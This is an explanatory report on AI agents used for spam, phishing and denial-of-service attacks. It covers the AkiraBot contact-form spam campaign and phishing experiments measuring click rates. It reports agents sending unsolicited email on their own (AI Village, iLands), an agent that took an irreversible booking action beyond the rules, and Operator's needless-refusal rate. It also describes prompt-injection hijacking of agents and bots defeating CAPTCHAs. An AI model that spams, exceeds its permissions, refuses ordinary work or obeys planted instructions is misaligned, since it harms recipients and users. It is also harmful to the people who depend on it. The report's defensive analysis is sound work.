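# Malicious users of AI agents for spam, phishing and distributed denial-of-service attacks

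## Agent services, their users and three kinds of abuse

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools such as a browser, an email account or a code interpreter to carry out a task in several steps. Most people use agents through an agent service, which a company, the agent provider, runs and offers through an account or a programming interface. The provider can see, limit or end a customer's use. Because agents can send messages, fill in forms and load web pages, a customer can also direct them to send spam, run a phishing campaign or help force a website offline. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* lists all three as forbidden uses, though its entry on spam mentions only government services, emergency systems and crisis helplines.

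### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A language model on its own produces text for a person to use. A developer can turn it into an agent, which also takes actions, by connecting it to tools and running it in a loop. The model receives a goal and outputs a first action, the surrounding software carries out that action, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists an agent's usual parts as the model, external tools, external data, memory and a planning process.

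Suppose someone wants to invite forty suppliers to a meeting. A chatbot only drafts the invitation. An agent with access to a mailbox can look up the addresses, write forty versions, send them, read the replies and write again to those who did not answer.

No agreed line separates AI agents from other AI systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products on the market at the end of 2025, counted a system as an agent if it worked with little supervision, pursued complex goals, acted on its surroundings and could adapt to new tasks. In practice, this meant looking for systems that could make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and could change things on a computer. Twelve of the products were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and thirteen were platforms on which businesses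 build automated workflows.

Staufer and colleagues point out that a chatbot mostly causes harm when a person acts on what it wrote, while an agent can cause harm directly. The same chat window may offer both, so readers can't tell from a report that a criminal "used ChatGPT" whether the AI sent anything or only supplied the wording.

### Spam, phishing and denial of service

Spam means unsolicited messages sent in bulk. Spamhaus, whose blocklists help mail systems reject known spammers, requires both conditions, so neither a sales enquiry to one stranger nor a newsletter to willing subscribers counts as spam. Whether a bulk message is spam depends on whether the recipient agreed to receive it, not on its content.

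Filters and limited sending capacity hold spam back. Internet providers forbid spam and close spammers' accounts, and much of the mail from blocklisted addresses is never delivered. Language models mainly make filtering harder, because they can easily word each message differently and mention the recipient's own business. Such mail might fall outside Spamhaus's definition of bulk mail, which requires "substantively identical content". Consent is a better test, since ten thousand unsolicited pitches are as much of a nuisance when each is worded differently as when they are all the same. Varying the wording doesn't increase sending capacity, because every message still needs an account, a server or a web form to carry it.

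Phishing is the use of deceptive messages or pages to make people give up credentials or money, or run harmful software. A phishing email sent to a million addresses is also spam. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or organisation. Its main limit is labour, because someone has to research the target, think of a believable pretext, write the message and perhaps keep up a correspondence. Criminals have therefore had to choose between reaching many people with a crude message and a few people with a good one. Language models can do this reading and writing, so spear phishing is the most obvious place for them to save attackers labour. Attackers still need a convincing fake page and somewhere to host it, but they can already rent these through phishing-as-a-service. Experiments on phishing often report a click-through rate, the share of recipients who click the link in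 a message. This rate is convenient to measure, but it is not a count of victims because some people who click go no further.

A denial-of-service attack overloads a website or network so that real users cannot reach it. CISA's *Understanding and Responding to Distributed Denial-of-Service Attacks* (2024), a guide that the US cyber security agency issued with the FBI and a body serving state and local governments, reserves that term for attacks from one computer or a handful. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack comes from many machines at once, often a botnet, which is a network of compromised devices under one party's control. CISA sorts the techniques into three types, which attackers can combine:

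- volume-based attacks fill the target's connection or exhaust its resources with sheer traffic;
- protocol-based attacks exploit weaknesses in the rules by which machines exchange data;
- application-layer attacks make a particular program on the target do expensive work, so they depend less on raw volume.

Most distributed denial-of-service attacks are limited by bandwidth and the number of machines. A language model can help somebody write attack software, but the text it produces adds no bandwidth. Attackers can increase traffic through amplification, measured as the number of requests that reach the target for each request the attacker sends. At an amplification of 100, ten requests a second become a thousand. An agent service that loads web pages for its users runs on well-connected machines, so if one instruction can trigger many page loads, the service could become a source of attack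 traffic.

### Malicious users, hijacked agents and malfunctions

An agent may send a phishing email because its user told it to, because an outsider interfered with it, or because it malfunctioned. The recipient sees the same email in each case, but the remedies are very different. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an early web-browsing agent, distinguishes between a "misaligned" user, website and model, and sets out different safeguards for each.

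A malicious user is a person who deliberately directs an agent to harm others. The main safeguards are refusal, in which the model declines requests it judges harmful, and usage controls, which are rules and technical limits on what users can do with a service, such as identity checks, monitoring and suspension. In OpenAI's internal tests, Operator refused 97% of tasks involving illicit activity, though the company warned that real use might differ from the test. However, on a standard test that included harmless requests, Operator avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI built it on.

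The malicious user may be someone other than the customer who holds the account. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical employee who asks a company's software-update agent to install a patch and also clear the firewall logs. The agent complies because its permissions allow it to. An agent provider looking at that account would see a legitimate business.

A hijacked agent is one that an outsider has turned against the wishes of its own user. The usual method, indirect prompt injection, is to plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against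 every model, but this doesn't show that hijacking is easy, and success rates differed sharply between models. In separate tests, CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to manipulate into sending phishing emails than leading American ones. The account behind such an email belongs to a victim, so suspending it may stop the messages but does nothing to the attacker. The lasting remedy is to make the agent better at ignoring planted instructions and to give it less access.

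A malfunctioning agent causes harm that nobody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a press report of an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, collected more everyday complaints from Reddit posts and interviews, such as misread instructions and mistaken purchases. Some malfunctions resemble deliberate abuse. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, imagine a badly configured price-monitoring agent that swamps another company's service with requests, which would look to that company much like an attack.

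The standard protection against malfunction is to have the agent ask the user before it does anything consequential. When OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, the agent made 13 troublesome errors, five of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person. Confirmation requests cut the risk by about 90%, but they don't protect against a malicious user, who will approve the requests.

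### The chain from user to target

A harmful task involves several parties, each of which sees a different part of it. To send a phishing email, for example, the user gives an instruction to the agent provider's software, which passes it to the model. The model outputs a command to an email tool, which sends the message to a mail host, and the host delivers it to the target.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can stop |
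|---|---|---|
| User | The goal and the agent's progress | The whole task |
| Agent provider | The account, the instructions and the actions taken on its own machines | The account, a particular tool, the pace of work |
| Model provider | Text entering and leaving the model, and the account that sent it | A single response, or the customer's access |
| Tool operator | The commands that reach the tool | Particular commands or connections |
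| Mail or web host | Messages or pages, their volume and the customer behind them | Delivery, hosting and the customer's account |
| Target and its internet provider | The message or traffic, and the address it came from | Traffic that reaches them, by filtering or blocking |

One company may occupy several of these positions. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for its ChatGPT Agent, so it can follow most of a task. Most of the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on another company's model, nearly always one from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Their builders reach the model with an API key, a secret code that ties a program's requests to a customer's account. According to Chocron and colleagues, the model provider in this arrangement logs every request and the account behind it but cannot see what the agent then did in the outside world, while the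 victim sees what the agent did but cannot tell which account was responsible.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that model providers nonetheless have the most leverage over misuse, because they decide who gets access to which capabilities. They concede, however, that refusals and content filters work much less well when the harm lies in a long series of steps than when it lies in a single request. Collecting the addresses of local businesses, writing a friendly introduction and sending an email are all ordinary office work. The abuse may show only in the volume, or in what the sender plans to do with the replies. A rate limit, which caps how many actions an account or machine may take in a given time, can curb the volume without any judgement about the content.

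A malicious user can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, on private machines without involving a provider. If the user rents the model from a hosting company instead, that company still has an account and a log. Chocron and colleagues expect many malicious users to stay with hosted models because they are easier to use and more capable, and they cite intrusions carried out with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The argument is plausible, but the cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies can detect and publicise abuse of their own services, while no provider is in a position to report abuse of a privately run model.

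The target's defences mostly work whether or not anyone knows an AI was involved. The measures that CISA recommends against DDoS attacks include traffic filtering, rate limits, spare capacity and puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs. An internet provider can block or reroute traffic before it arrives, and a specialist mitigation service can absorb more of it than most websites could alone. The target generally lacks an agent identifier, which is information attached to an agent that shows which agent it is and who is responsible for it.

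### What the AI contributed

Spam, phishing and DDoS attacks are much older than language models, so an AI's involvement in an attack does not show that it made a difference. Judging its effect in each case requires knowing whether the AI wrote the text, chose the targets, took the actions or supplied the traffic, and whether ordinary software could have done the same.

Without AI, a mail-merge program can put each recipient's name into a template, a scraper can gather addresses from thousands of websites, and a short script can fill in a form or request a page repeatedly. If a campaign would have run much the same with a fixed template instead of a model, the AI contributed wording at most. It contributed more if it read each target's website and found a specific detail to mention, or handled an unfamiliar page where a script would have failed. An agent also makes a difference if it lowers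 the cost or skill required, for example by letting an unskilled person do in an afternoon what a patient criminal could already do by hand.

The answer also determines which controls could have worked. If a model only wrote the text, its provider could have declined the request, but only the mail or web host could have stopped the sending. If the agent itself opened the pages and sent the messages, the agent provider could have halted it midway. If the traffic came from the provider's own servers, the provider could have blocked it without working out what the user intended.

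## AkiraBot and spam through website contact forms

AkiraBot is a program that posted advertisements through the contact forms and chat boxes of small businesses' websites, using an OpenAI model to write each one. The main source on it is *AkiraBot*, a report that Alex Delamotte and Jim Walter of the security company SentinelOne published in April 2025. They had found copies of the program's files, including its logs, so they could tell which tasks used the language model and which used ordinary code. The program is named after web addresses in its messages and is unrelated to the ransomware group Akira.

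### Targets and growth

The advertisements offered search engine optimisation (SEO), work meant to raise a website's position in search results, under the brand names Akira and ServiceWrap. 404 Media's *Scammers Used OpenAI to Flood the Web with SEO Spam* put the price at about $30 a month for a promised place on the front page, and called the offer a scam. SentinelOne used the milder terms "low-quality" and "dubious". On the review site Trustpilot, both brands had many similar five-star reviews and a few one-star complaints about fraud or spam. SentinelOne suspected that the operator had generated some of the five-star reviews but could not be certain.

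Contact forms suit spammers because the forms have to accept messages from strangers, and website owners have a reason to read them because some come from customers. A form also usually sends messages through the website's own mail system, so blocklists of known spammers' addresses do little to stop the spam.

The oldest AkiraBot files date from September 2024, when the program was named Shopbot, probably because it targeted shops built with Shopify. Later versions also targeted websites made with GoDaddy, Wix and Squarespace, which are popular with small firms that have no technical staff, and newer ones also sent messages through live chat boxes. Every version contained one of the same two OpenAI API keys and shared other login details, which suggests that one actor was responsible for them all.

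The business is older than its use of AI. Its first web address was registered in January 2022, and SentinelOne found a spam comment from 2023 that promoted the same services. Those earlier campaigns used consistent wording, so the sellers were already spamming without a model to vary the text.

### What the model did and what the scripts did

The operator chose a list of websites and set how many to process at once. For each site, a script copied text from the pages and sent it, along with the site's name and a general outline of the sales pitch, to GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The model returned a message that included a short description of the business, as though the sender had looked at the site. Other scripts found the form, submitted the message and logged the result. The program also made its traffic look like it came from ordinary visitors and got past tests that websites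 use to tell people from software.

AkiraBot was a fixed program that called a model at one step, and was only borderline an agent. The model did not pick the websites, open the pages or work out what to do when a submission failed. It made no tool calls, while Staufer and colleagues required three. The program as a whole could be called an agent because it pursued a goal on the open web with little supervision, but the same is true of much older spam software.

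SentinelOne believes AkiraBot targeted 420,000 websites. At five minutes per website, a person would need 35,000 hours to write the messages, and no spammer would have paid for that. The realistic alternative was the template the sellers had used before, perhaps with the name of each business filled in. Compared with that template, the model added a relevant remark about the recipient and varied the text every time.

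### Why varied wording weakens filters

*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes several common ways to filter spam. Some filters give a message points for suspicious features and reject it if the total exceeds a set score. Others learn from past spam and legitimate messages and classify new messages by their similarity to these.

Spam is much easier to filter when the same text is sent repeatedly. If a spammer sends one text to a thousand websites and a few recipients report it, a filter can reject the remaining copies with hardly any risk of blocking genuine mail. When a model rewrites the text each time, the reported copy no longer matches the rest, so the filter has to recognise the sales pitch itself. This is harder because real suppliers also write to small businesses offering to improve their websites.

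SentinelOne said the variation "likely helps" messages get past filters, but did not test this. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) supports this with evidence from phishing emails. Gmail's filter classified about 97% of a set of emails correctly, but 88% after a model reworded the phishing messages using a few examples. The experiment did not test contact forms, and the drop might be larger or smaller for advertisements.

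The advertised web addresses were easier to block. Each message had to direct the reader to a page where the sellers could take an order, so the model could change everything except the address. The operator rotated the addresses too, but SentinelOne listed only 34, most of them variations on the two brand names. If the list is complete and each website received one message, each address was sent to more than 12,000 websites on average. A filter that blocked one address could reject all the messages containing it, however they were worded. The operator could register more addresses, but that takes money and effort, whereas the model can reword a message with almost none of either.

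Other spammers have adopted the same technique. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that language models had generated at least 51% of the spam in their dataset by April 2025, and found signs that attackers used them to polish emails and to produce several versions of the same one. The university's news item, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), applies the figure to spam in general, which is a stronger claim than the estimate supports. The estimate also depends on software that guesses from the text whether a model wrote it. It measures only authorship, so it would include an email that a model wrote but a conventional mailing program sent.

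### How many websites received the spam

SentinelOne reported that AkiraBot had targeted more than 420,000 websites and successfully spammed more than 80,000, or about 19% of those targeted. It also reported 11,000 failures. If only the recorded successes and failures are counted, the success rate is about 88%.

The 80,000 successes and 11,000 failures are from archives dated January 2025, though the failures include some from earlier runs. SentinelOne reached the figure of 420,000 targets by combining all the submission logs it had and removing duplicates. The 19% success rate is probably too low, because it was calculated by dividing successes from some of the files by targets from all of them. The 88% rate is a fairer comparison, but it leaves out websites for which the program recorded neither a success nor a failure, for example because it crashed or never found a form.

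It is unclear whether the figures of 80,000 and 420,000 measure different things. SentinelOne took both from the program's submission logs, but the program recorded failures in separate files. If the submission logs held only successes, the number of spammed websites would be close to 420,000. SentinelOne described the larger figure as the number "targeted" and did not explain how the two figures relate.

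The operator's own records indicate that AkiraBot got messages into at least 80,000 websites by January 2025, but they don't support a success rate. A "success" in these records means that a website accepted the submission. A filter may have discarded the message afterwards, or the owner may have deleted it unread. SentinelOne published no figures on replies or sales, so nobody outside the operation knows whether it made money.

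Neither percentage measures what the AI contributed. Whether a form accepts a message depends mostly on the scripts that fill it in. The model's wording matters more later, when a filter scans the message or a person reads it. Measuring the effect of the wording would require comparing template messages with model-written ones sent to similar websites, and SentinelOne had no such data.

### OpenAI's response

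After SentinelOne shared its findings, OpenAI said that using its output for spam broke its policies. It said it had disabled "the API key involved" and would disable any related assets it found. SentinelOne had found two keys in the files, but OpenAI mentioned disabling only one.

The sequence suggests that OpenAI's own monitoring had not stopped the operation. The files go back to September 2024, so the operator probably had access to the model for about half a year. OpenAI may have had suspicions earlier, but it mentioned none in its statement and thanked SentinelOne for the information.

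This is less surprising given what OpenAI could see. One message for each of 420,000 websites, spread over seven months, comes to about 2,000 a day, which a legitimate marketing company might also generate. Each request was for a friendly sales message to a named business, and a model that refused such requests would be useless to honest advertisers. OpenAI could not see the messages being submitted, because that happened on other machines. The requests were suspicious only as a group, because one customer was asking for the same pitch to a huge number of unrelated businesses. Even that doesn't prove spam, since OpenAI could not tell whether the businesses had agreed to hear from the sender. SentinelOne could connect the key to the spam because it had the operator's files.

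Disabling an API key does limited damage to such an operation. The operator keeps the scripts, target lists and web addresses, and can open another account, switch to another company's model or go back to templates. SentinelOne expected the campaign to keep evolving.

### Unsolicited email from autonomous agents

From late 2025, agents began to do work that AkiraBot had left to its operator and scripts. An early example is AI Village, a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives several agents computers, email accounts and an open-ended goal. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published in November 2025, four agents running on Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so many of the emails can't have reached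 anyone.

On Christmas Day 2025, the goal of the agents in the AI Village project was to "do random acts of kindness". *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what followed from the project's logs. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 picked Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, found a working email address for him, wrote a six-paragraph letter of thanks and sent it through the Gmail website. It wrote to two other well-known programmers in the same half hour. Pike responded with a furious public post. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes a summary in which AI Village reported "hundreds of unsolicited emails" from the agents and complaints from other recipients.

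Nobody at Sage had asked for a mass mailing. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said the team had since told the agents not to send unsolicited email and that the agents were complying so far. Willison at first thought it would be better to take away the agents' email accounts, but then pointed out that an agent with free use of a computer could sign up for another one. An instruction may be enough when the operator wants the emails to stop, but a malicious user would not give one.

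The largest case so far involves iLands, a platform on which people set up agents that offer paid services to strangers. Kgomo, in *When the Senders Are Machines*, notes that the platform's documentation allows agents to have their own email addresses and contact people, subject to permissions. The agents use their earnings to pay for the computing they run on. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the journalist Ernie Smith reports receiving over a dozen of their pitches in three days, mostly offers to do research for about $25. One agent found a historical myth on the error page of Smith's website, opened its pitch by correcting it, and built its offer around the mistake. AkiraBot's messages also referred to the recipient's website, but its model filled in an outline that the operator had supplied.

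*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reported that Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies the moral status of AI, had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money or paid work. The founder of iLands, Kaixin Tang, apologised and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. This is the company's account of its own service, but it fits the odd mixture of offers that journalists received, including one to describe what can be seen on street-view maps.

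The iLands emails also make it harder to say what counts as bulk. If 40 agents each write to Sebo once, none of them has sent bulk email, and a rate limit on each agent would not help. Only the platform can see that all 40 are writing to the same person. Tang said that iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was reviewing rate limits, ways to stop agents contacting people who objected, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would presumably prevent several agents from emailing the same person.

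None of these senders was clearly a malicious user. The people behind them set goals such as kindness or earning money, and the agents chose unsolicited email as a way to pursue them. A malfunction can have a similar result. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes a personal assistant that sent over 500 messages to its owner and his wife and also wrote to random contacts. The iLands agents were also easy to block because the emails that Smith received all came from one domain, which someone trying to evade filters would avoid.

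A spammer who already has a target list and a working script would often do worse by switching to an agent. AI Village's agent took about 15 minutes per email on Christmas Day, and operating a website through its buttons takes many calls to a model, where AkiraBot needed one. The returns have also been poor. Koebler (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, quotes an email from an agent called Kudzu, whose creator had told it to earn money. According to the email, Kudzu had used $147.17 of computing and earned nothing.

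Agents are more useful to spammers where scripts fail, such as on an unfamiliar website or in deciding whom to approach. Using agents could therefore weaken some defences against programs like AkiraBot. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered AkiraBot Evades CAPTCHA to Spam 80,000 Websites*, Walter advised website owners to add more complex, interactive challenges instead of relying on the usual tests for human visitors. A script written for one kind of form would struggle with these, but an agent that can operate Gmail might not. Existing checks still catch some agents. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an email in September 2026 from a self-described autonomous agent that had tried to earn money online. The email said that some sites had blocked it through tests for human visitors, the reputation of its internet address or the newness of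 its accounts. Schneier accepted that a person might have staged this.

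## Experiments on whether automated phishing works

AkiraBot's logs recorded whether websites accepted its messages, but not whether the messages persuaded anyone. Phishing experiments come closer to measuring persuasion, because researchers send the emails and record who clicks. The best-known test of an AI agent, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the results are a historical baseline.

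*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal version of the study. It appeared in June 2026 and reports the same number of participants and the same four click-through rates, so the study is older than the journal date may suggest.

### The 2024 experiment

The researchers recruited 101 people through university email lists and flyers on and around university campuses, offering a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. Each person gave an affiliation and a field of work or study. The researchers said they would use these details to send targeted marketing emails. They did not mention phishing or recording clicks, because a warning would have made people unusually suspicious. A university ethics board approved the deception, and the participants learned the real purpose afterwards.

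For half the participants, an AI tool did the research and the writing. An agent built on GPT-4o searched the web for each person, read pages such as personal websites and social media, and stopped when it had enough material, typically after two to five sources. It compiled a profile of the person's interests, projects and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email to fit the profile, and the software sent it and logged any click. The tool was closer to an agent than AkiraBot was, because the model chose what to look up and which pages to read.

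The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. They published percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Group | Email | Clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A spam email, adapted for the test | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | One email, written by hand for the whole group | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated | A different email for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% |
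| Automated with human help | As above, but a person could correct the research or the text | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The human helpers had little to do. They corrected the research for 8% of the emails and the text for 48%. Three quarters of the text changes were minor, such as replacing a word. Across both AI groups, the agent found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. In another 8% it found the right person but not much about them, and in 4% it profiled the wrong person.

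### What groups of 25 can show

The percentages look precise, but each comes from about 25 people. A 95% interval shows how much chance could have affected a result: if researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. For a click-through rate *p* in a group of *n* people, the usual approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

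In the fully automated group, *p* is 14/26, or 0.538, and *n* is 26. The square root is about 0.098, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.19, or 19 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 35% to 73%. For the human experts' group of 24, the margin is 20 points. The approximation works badly for the control group because so few people clicked. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small counts, gives about 4% to 29%.

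The gap between the automated emails and the control is 42 percentage points, with an interval from about 20 to 65, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison with human experts is much weaker. Heiding and colleagues concluded that the AI performed "on par" with experts, and the two rates are almost identical. But the interval for the difference extends about 28 points in each direction, so an experiment of this size could easily have missed a large difference.

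A mistake in the experts' emails makes their result even less certain. In 11 of the 24 emails, the link covered far more of the text than the researchers had intended. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as planned. These numbers are too small to show that the mistake attracted clicks, but without it the AI and the experts might not have tied.

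The control email also doesn't represent ordinary phishing well. The researchers started with spam from their own inboxes, but email programs blocked it, so they toned it down until it arrived. This probably made it more successful than typical spam, much of which never reaches anyone. But the control advertised a workshop costing $320, while the experts' email made a more attractive offer, inviting people to apply for research positions. The control as printed also gives a start date in February 2024, while the experts' email had a deadline in November 2024. If the researchers sent it in that form, the workshop's start date had already passed, and some of the gap between 12% and 54% would come from the difference in offers rather than from AI or tailoring.

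Heiding and colleagues also saw a large improvement since the previous year. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), by much the same team, tested 112 people. An article on Schneier on Security, *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, gave that study's click-through rates as 37% for emails by GPT-4, 74% for emails that people wrote with a set of rules called the V-Triad, and 62% for a combination. Between the studies, the rate for AI emails rose by 17 points and the rate for human-written emails fell by 20. More than half of the narrowing of the gap therefore came from the fall in the human rate, which better models cannot explain. Different participants and different emails could have affected both rates.

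### Time, cost and detection

The savings in labour are clearer than the differences in persuasion. Heiding and colleagues did the agent's job by hand for four targets. On average, research took 23 minutes 27 seconds and writing took 10 minutes 10 seconds, about 34 minutes in all. Checking and correcting the agent's work took 2 minutes 41 seconds per email, a saving of 92%. The paper's economic analysis gives 4 minutes 24 seconds for the same group, which would make the saving 87%. Full automation needed no human time per email and cost about four cents in fees to OpenAI and Anthropic.

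Those four cents exclude the work of building the tool, which the researchers put at roughly 260 hours, or $16,120 at a machine learning engineer's wages. They also estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. This estimate is much less certain because they had no data on how often a click earns a criminal money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate marketing. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Kao, who co-wrote the study, and others describe it as a 50-fold reduction in costs, which is a different claim.

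The researchers also tested whether models could recognise phishing. In a first trial with 20 emails, five models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked only what its sender intended, but some, such as Mistral's, then raised many false alarms. In a larger trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones, far better than GPT-4o. It caught every email that an AI had written. Its published scores imply that all ten it missed were among the 53 ordinary phishing emails, most of which came from public collections.

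This is encouraging, but the test was easier than detecting phishing in a real inbox. The AI-written emails all came from the same instructions, so they were probably similar. Claude could also see the sender's address and often gave it as a reason for suspicion. The result is therefore weak evidence about phishing from a genuine account that an attacker has taken over. The test also included only 18 legitimate emails, and a detector that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of them. The university mail system studied in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) delivered 30 million emails in 90 days. If nearly all of them were legitimate, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 300,000.

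### A test on 9,129 university employees

Bethany and colleagues tested lateral phishing, which comes from a compromised account inside the recipient's own organisation, so the sender's address doesn't reveal the attack. They worked with a university's security team, which already ran monthly phishing exercises, and sent one simulated email to each of 9,129 employees, including student workers. The emails appeared to come from inside the university and bypassed its filters.

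AI did less in this experiment than in the 2024 one. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote one email for each of the same three prompts. The three emails were a supervisor's request for information about professional development, an offer of glasses for a coming solar eclipse, and a job offer from an unfamiliar colleague. The researchers then slightly adjusted the human versions to make their sender, subject and urgency similar to those of GPT-4's versions. Nobody researched individual recipients, though the security team's system could insert details such as names.

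| Topic | Clicked: human text | Clicked: GPT-4 text | Entered data: human text | Entered data: GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

About 1,500 people received each author's email on each topic, so chance affects these results much less than those of the 2024 experiment. The margin of error on GPT-4's 21.3% click rate is about two percentage points, compared with 19 for the automated group in 2024. GPT-4 matched the professional on two topics and did better on the eclipse email. Over all three topics, 12.2% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails and 10.9% on the professional's, a difference that could be due to chance.

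Even a large sample of recipients can't show that GPT-4 is generally better at this kind of email, because each writer wrote only one eclipse email. The result might reflect a lucky phrase or subject line. A fairer test would use many emails from each writer.

The email's topic affected click rates far more than whether a human or an AI wrote it. Combining the human-written and AI-written versions, 21.5% of recipients clicked on the supervisor's request and 4.7% on the job offer, a ratio of about 4.6. This is about as large as the well-known ratio between 54% and 12%, even though both topics had the same authors and were tested on the same workforce. A researcher who compared an AI-written supervisor's request with a human-written job offer could have wrongly concluded that AI made phishing more than four times as effective.

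The university also recorded that 463 of the 1,052 people who clicked (44%) went on to enter data. About half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request did so, compared with fewer than a quarter for the job offer. The 2024 experiment measured only clicks, so it is unclear how many of its participants would have entered data.

In a follow-up questionnaire, 34 of the people who had entered data rated their reasons from 1 to 5. The internal address scored highest, at 4.77, followed by confidence in the sender's identity at 4.51 and the email's relevance at 4.35. Urgency scored only 3.43. Some respondents had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier the same day. The researchers could not have known that, but a plausible request sent to thousands of people will reach some of them at the right moment.

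### Whether tailoring works

Neither the 2024 experiment nor the university test isolates the effect of tailoring. Heiding and colleagues varied the offer and who wrote the email as well as the amount of personal detail, and their individually tailored emails did no better than the experts' single email. However, about 40% of participants in the AI groups who answered a follow-up question said the tailoring had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group.

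Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a better test in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sending emails to 7,700 people. Their software started with an email address, searched the web for information about its owner and wrote a message tailored to that person. The tailored emails had almost three times the click rate of generic phishing. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the work, gives the effect as threefold in one place and a factor of 2.4 in another, possibly because the study used more than one comparison. A safe reading is that the tailored emails had two to three times the click rate of generic ones.

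According to the security vendor Phishing Tackle, the emails cost about three US cents each, and a partner university sent them as part of its existing phishing awareness programme. The experiment is the strongest evidence that automated tailoring works on people at their ordinary jobs. Unlike the volunteers in 2024, the recipients had not supplied their details for the experiment, so the software had to identify them from an address alone.

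For ethical reasons, other researchers have avoided sending tailored phishing to real targets. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of people rated AI-written emails, another rated real phishing emails, and both groups also rated some harmless emails. Ratings are useful for comparing texts, but people asked to judge an email are more alert than people clearing their inbox.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of survey to test which details make phishing emails more effective. The researchers told 180 working adults in the United States that they would see simulated phishing, and asked them for facts about their jobs. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person at four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the person's workplace. The second added their name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the highest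 added a colleague's name and a project they shared.

Each additional level of detail raised the average rating for how convincing an email was by only 2.4 points out of 100, or about seven points from the lowest level to the highest. The odds that a participant would choose "open the link" rose by 28% per level, which roughly doubles them over the three steps. These are odds rather than probabilities, and they measure what people said they would do. As the detail increased, participants who did not intend to click became less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it. If real employees behaved the same way, security teams would hear about fewer of the most carefully tailored emails.

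Participants trusted emails that fitted their role and routine, but became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a colleague would not normally have raised the matter by email. Francia and colleagues had accurate information because the participants provided it. An agent that relies on public web pages will sometimes find an old job title or details about the wrong person, and a generic email might work better on those targets.

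### Why the click rates differ

Across these experiments, click-through rates for emails written with AI or by skilled people range from about 4% to 74%. Much of this variation comes from factors other than the quality of the writing.

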